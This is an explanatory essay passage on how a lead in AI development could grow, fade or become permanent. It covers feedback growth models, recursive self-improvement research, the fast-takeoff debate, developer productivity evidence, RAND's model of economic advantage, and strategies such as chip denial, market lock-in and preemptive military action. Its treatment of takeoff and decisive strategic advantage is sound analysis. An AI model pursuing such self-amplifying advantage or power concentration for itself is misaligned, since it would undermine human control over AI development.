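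That time has already run out for some kinds of attack. Software developers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw and exploit it. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which ranked six to seven months behind the frontier, had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

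## When a lead can grow or become permanent

A lead of six or seven months matters more when AI is progressing faster. AI could speed up its own development, as better models help researchers build still better ones. This feedback could make the same few months a much larger advantage, even if the leader's head start does not grow.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Suppose capability C raises the speed of research, so that

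dC/dt = a × C^p

Here a is a constant and p measures the strength of the feedback. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even without a ceiling. If p is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, as with the rumour that became more exciting as it spread.

Take p = 2, the standard hyperbolic case. Dividing both sides by C² and integrating gives

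C = 1 / (a × (T − t))

where T is the date on which the formula reaches infinity. A follower on the same curve with a delay of τ reaches infinity at T + τ, so the ratio of leader to follower is

L/F = 1 + τ/(T − t)

The table shows a follower three months behind. The leader's capability a year before T counts as 1.

| Time before the leader's curve diverges | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
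| 12 months | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 month | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 week | 52 | 3.7 | 14 |

The time lead is three months in every row, but the ratio rises from 1.25 to 4 in eleven months. On an exponential curve, the ratio would also have stayed the same.

Weak feedback can instead make a lead fade, even if neither developer's capability levels off. With p = 1/2, capability grows as the square of time, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls towards 1.

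### A steep curve with a ceiling

Nothing real becomes infinite, so a ceiling has to come back into the calculation. On a logistic curve, the difference between leader and follower peaks at K·tanh(rτ/4), as derived earlier. For a three-month lead this gives:

| Growth rate r (per year) | Time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 years | 6% of the ceiling |
| 4 | 13 months | 24% |
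| 12 | 4.4 months | 64% |

The ceiling and the delay are the same in all three rows. In the last row, the gap peaks when the leader is at 82% of the ceiling and the follower is at 18%. It stays above half the ceiling for about two and a half months, and six months after the peak it has shrunk to 1% of the ceiling. Saturation closes the gap quickly, but it doesn't limit how large the gap becomes first, which depends on how steep the curve is. A leader that uses those months to do something irreversible keeps the benefit after the follower catches up.

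In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models how feedback could produce such a curve. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. This ratio works like the R0 of an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and below 1 the effect dies away. Near a fixed limit, progress becomes so hard that the ratio always falls back below 1, and the burst of self-amplifying growth ends by itself.

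The burst can still greatly change the timing. In Burtsev's example without feedback, the climb from 50% to 80% of the limit takes 72 years. With the strongest feedback he tried, it takes less than six months. He chose these parameters for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

In his model, a small gain can multiply only once per development cycle, even if research takes no time, because it must be built into a finished successor before it can help develop the next one. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the gain can at most double every six months.

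### The dispute over a fast takeoff

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the climb from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reasoned that if this climb takes only days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to be going through it at once, since competing projects are often months apart. If it takes decades, many projects will probably go through it together. His argument therefore depends on both the delay between projects and the steepness of the curve, which the product rτ combines.

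Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects a takeoff fast enough for one project to gain a large lead over the others. His main evidence is human evolution, which *The Curve of Capability* treated as an exception. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design but have come nowhere near reaching the Moon. He concludes that an AI system could likewise contain 95% of its successor's technology and have almost none of its impact. He thinks the world economy may look ordinary until shortly before the end.

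The economist Robin Hanson argued against him in an online debate in 2008. Hanson expects useful ability to consist of many separate improvements, which organisations trade and copy. To leave everyone behind, a project would have to improve faster than the rest of the world combined, without benefiting from others' work.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano also expects gradual change. He argues that before anyone builds an AI system that transforms the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable, and investors will put a lot of money into it. In 2018 he made this testable by predicting that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any past growth in world output. He thinks the jump from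 chimpanzees to humans is a poor guide, because evolution did not select for general usefulness, whereas AI developers aim for it. Yudkowsky replies that this difference shows only that the path to general ability might be smooth.

The smooth progress Christiano describes gives followers warning but does not keep them close to the leader. The hyperbolic and logistic curves above are smooth, and they still turn a three-month lead into a huge gap. The sharing Hanson describes does more to keep followers close, because it moves them forward along with the leader, as in Kokotajlo's model of public and private ideas.

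Burtsev models how laboratories gain from each other's improvements. If each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 when working alone, its gains die away. If each also gets 0.4 from the other's improvements, the number for the pair is 1.1 and their joint progress amplifies itself. In his simulations, an open group of developers climbed from 50% to 80% of the limit in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the first of several closed laboratories. The closed laboratories' capabilities gradually drew apart. With these invented numbers, openness keeps rivals closer together but makes the whole field's takeoff steeper.

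### When better software is enough

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) think that if AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, progress would plausibly accelerate without any new chips. More efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or better ones. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

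Whether progress speeds up depends on how much more work each doubling of software efficiency needs than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes the automated researchers a year, after which they do twice as much research per month. If each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes under seven, and in theory all the later ones happen within four years of the start. If each needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and progress slows down. If each needs exactly twice as much, every doubling takes a year.

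In Eth and Davidson's model, AI progress accelerates if software efficiency grows faster than the research effort behind it. They estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months, and conclude that it has probably grown faster than effort.

Eth and Davidson examine two obstacles that would slow progress. A fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments, and training a new model can take months. But they note that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. For example, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Developers could use such savings to shorten training, although they would then have less compute for larger models.

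*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the METR economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, is more cautious about these limits. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Training as a whole can then at most double in efficiency, however good that process becomes. Similarly, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. The economists call the result a growth spurt, which feels like an explosion until the unimproved part limits further gains. The acceleration could also be confined to work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, and have much less effect on the wider economy.

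### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and his colleagues estimated whether today's partly automated research could accelerate without any further growth in staff or compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gained from better AI × AI improvement gained from better algorithms > 1

The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which gives 1. For the third, they estimate that capability rises by 6.5 ECI points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The remaining quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. At exactly that rate, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, which is the same borderline as in Forethought's account.

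The actual figure is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

This conclusion is fragile. An Epoch AI writer's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research rises from 1 to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. Other possible errors would have the opposite effect. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research effort may now be growing faster than they assumed. In a July 2026 note for METR on an earlier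 version of the paper, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The 9% figure is also an average since February 2025. The economists expect the benefit per point to be rising, because early language models were almost useless to researchers, while recent ones do much of the work.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Most of what outsiders know about AI's share of AI research comes from the developers, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is a much-quoted source. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it introduced its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic also reports that the lines of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In its comparison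 of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for 2025 models.

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress because an AI system can easily write more code than a job needs. Choosing good research directions matters more for feedback, but the reported improvement in that skill is much smaller.

Figures from OpenAI mostly show how heavily researchers use AI. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal programming agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of such agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 worth in late August. OpenAI probably benefits from this use, or it wouldn't allow it, but the figures don't measure how much the agents add to research output.

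Surveys of productivity depend on people judging their own work. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4- to 2-fold, much less than Anthropic's staff did. In a 2025 experiment, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers less productive. The tools have improved greatly since, so the result is weak evidence about their effect today, but it is a reason to want experiments as well as surveys. METR's later assessment of Anthropic, described above, was only a partial outside check.

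In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about a different event, which could happen without the faster growth in effective compute.

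### RAND's model of economic advantage

A lead could also grow through ordinary business, without AI that improves itself. Sytsma calls the result a decisive economic advantage, in which an early lead keeps widening and the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter.

Ignoring hardware for a moment, and once the initial head start has faded, his model of the gaps between two economies comes down to two equations. Write x for the technology gap and z for the deployment gap:

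dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

A negative λ means that a gap shrinks by itself as knowledge spreads. The number β measures how much a leader learns from wider use of its AI, and ρ measures how much better technology widens use. If both λs are negative, the gaps still grow whenever

β × ρ > λx × λz

Suppose both λs are −0.2, so each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. If β and ρ are both 0.9, the left side is 0.81, the right side is 0.04, and the lead compounds. If instead β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and both λs are −0.25, the left side is 0.005, the right side is 0.0625, and the lead fades. A positive λx, which means better AI directly speeds up AI research, always makes the lead compound while hardware is plentiful.

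A shortage of hardware can stop this process, because a leader learns only from the AI it can run. But the shortage can also protect the leader, becoming what Sytsma calls a moat, if higher income pays for more hardware, which supports more AI and still higher income. In his model, the shortage can entrench a leader that reinvests much of its extra income, but it holds back one that reinvests little.

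Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameters. In about a fifth of the runs, the two economies converged. Between 39% and 62% of runs, depending on the scenario, reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. In the rest, the economies diverged slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%. It hardly changed the share that converged, because convergence depends on the feedback and not on the size of the initial lead.

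Self-improving technology was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Of the 82 runs without it, reinvestment in hardware drove the gap in 80, and learning from deployment alone drove it in two. Sytsma reports that the median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities for the real world. He drew λx evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which means about five in eight runs assumed that a technology lead reinforces itself. He based the upper limit on Eth and Davidson's work, so the results do not independently confirm their view. His ranges favour growth even when λx is negative, because λx × λz is only about 0.03 at the middle of the ranges for fading gaps, and two numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 have a larger product about 85% of the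 time.

The model also has no ceiling on technology. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would grow very large but not without limit. He assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and works reliably, and he leaves out alliances and military power. The model is mainly useful for identifying which quantities to watch. A country whose AI models are no better than its rival's could still pull ahead if it earns more from them and spends the proceeds on building more data centres.

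### Making a short lead permanent

Even if every technology gap eventually closes, a leader may use a temporary gap to change something else. Its ability to do so depends largely on how long the action takes compared with the time lead.

One method is to deny rivals what they need to catch up. A leader could buy most of the available advanced chips, or persuade its government to restrict their sale. Building its own supply would take much longer. Sytsma cites 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. A developer with a six-month lead could secure existing supplies but could not finish a new factory or data centre before the lead ran out. It would also have to keep denying rivals supplies after its technology lead had gone, and export controls have so far mainly caused delay.

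Capturing markets and data is slower but needs no coercion. Customers who have rebuilt their business around one supplier may stay with it even when a rival offers an equally good model, and their use gives the supplier data and revenue. Governments can strengthen this lock-in by setting technical standards and restricting which suppliers public bodies may use. In Sytsma's simulations, learning from users was almost never enough by itself, which suggests that a leader would also need a hardware advantage.

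Political power may be easier to keep than a technological lead. Cunningham and his colleagues point out that rapid change could temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions. For example, the first government with very effective automated surveillance might use it to remove its opponents. It would not lose power just because other countries later got the same technology.

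Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" brings military action to mind. A state with far better AI might disable a rival's weapons, communications or data centres before the rival could defend them. But a state with that opportunity might not take it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet programme, and its monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

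### Why rivals may act first

A rival that expects to fall behind permanently has a strong reason to act while it still can. It might steal the leader's model, sabotage its data centres, join forces with other followers or threaten war. A country with nuclear weapons can make such a threat even if its AI is much worse. The leader would then have a few months to both stay ahead in research and overcome the rival's defences.

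Sytsma tested how well a follower's countermeasures work. One package slows the leader's research and its access to hardware. When the follower applied it strongly, but only after the leader had become five times as rich, it prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving technology and only 12% of the cases with it. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. A milder strategy of limiting the leader's access to foreign markets prevented fewer than 1% of the extreme outcomes in the cases with self-improving technology. The 93% comes from only about 80 runs, and in reality the leader would respond to the measures.

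Acting early requires knowing that the lead has begun to compound. In Burtsev's model, self-amplifying growth at first looks like ordinary progress, because the rate of amplification starts near zero. Companies may also use their best models internally for weeks or months before outsiders see them. A rival could mistake a fast but temporary advance for a permanent one and attack a leader it would soon have caught.
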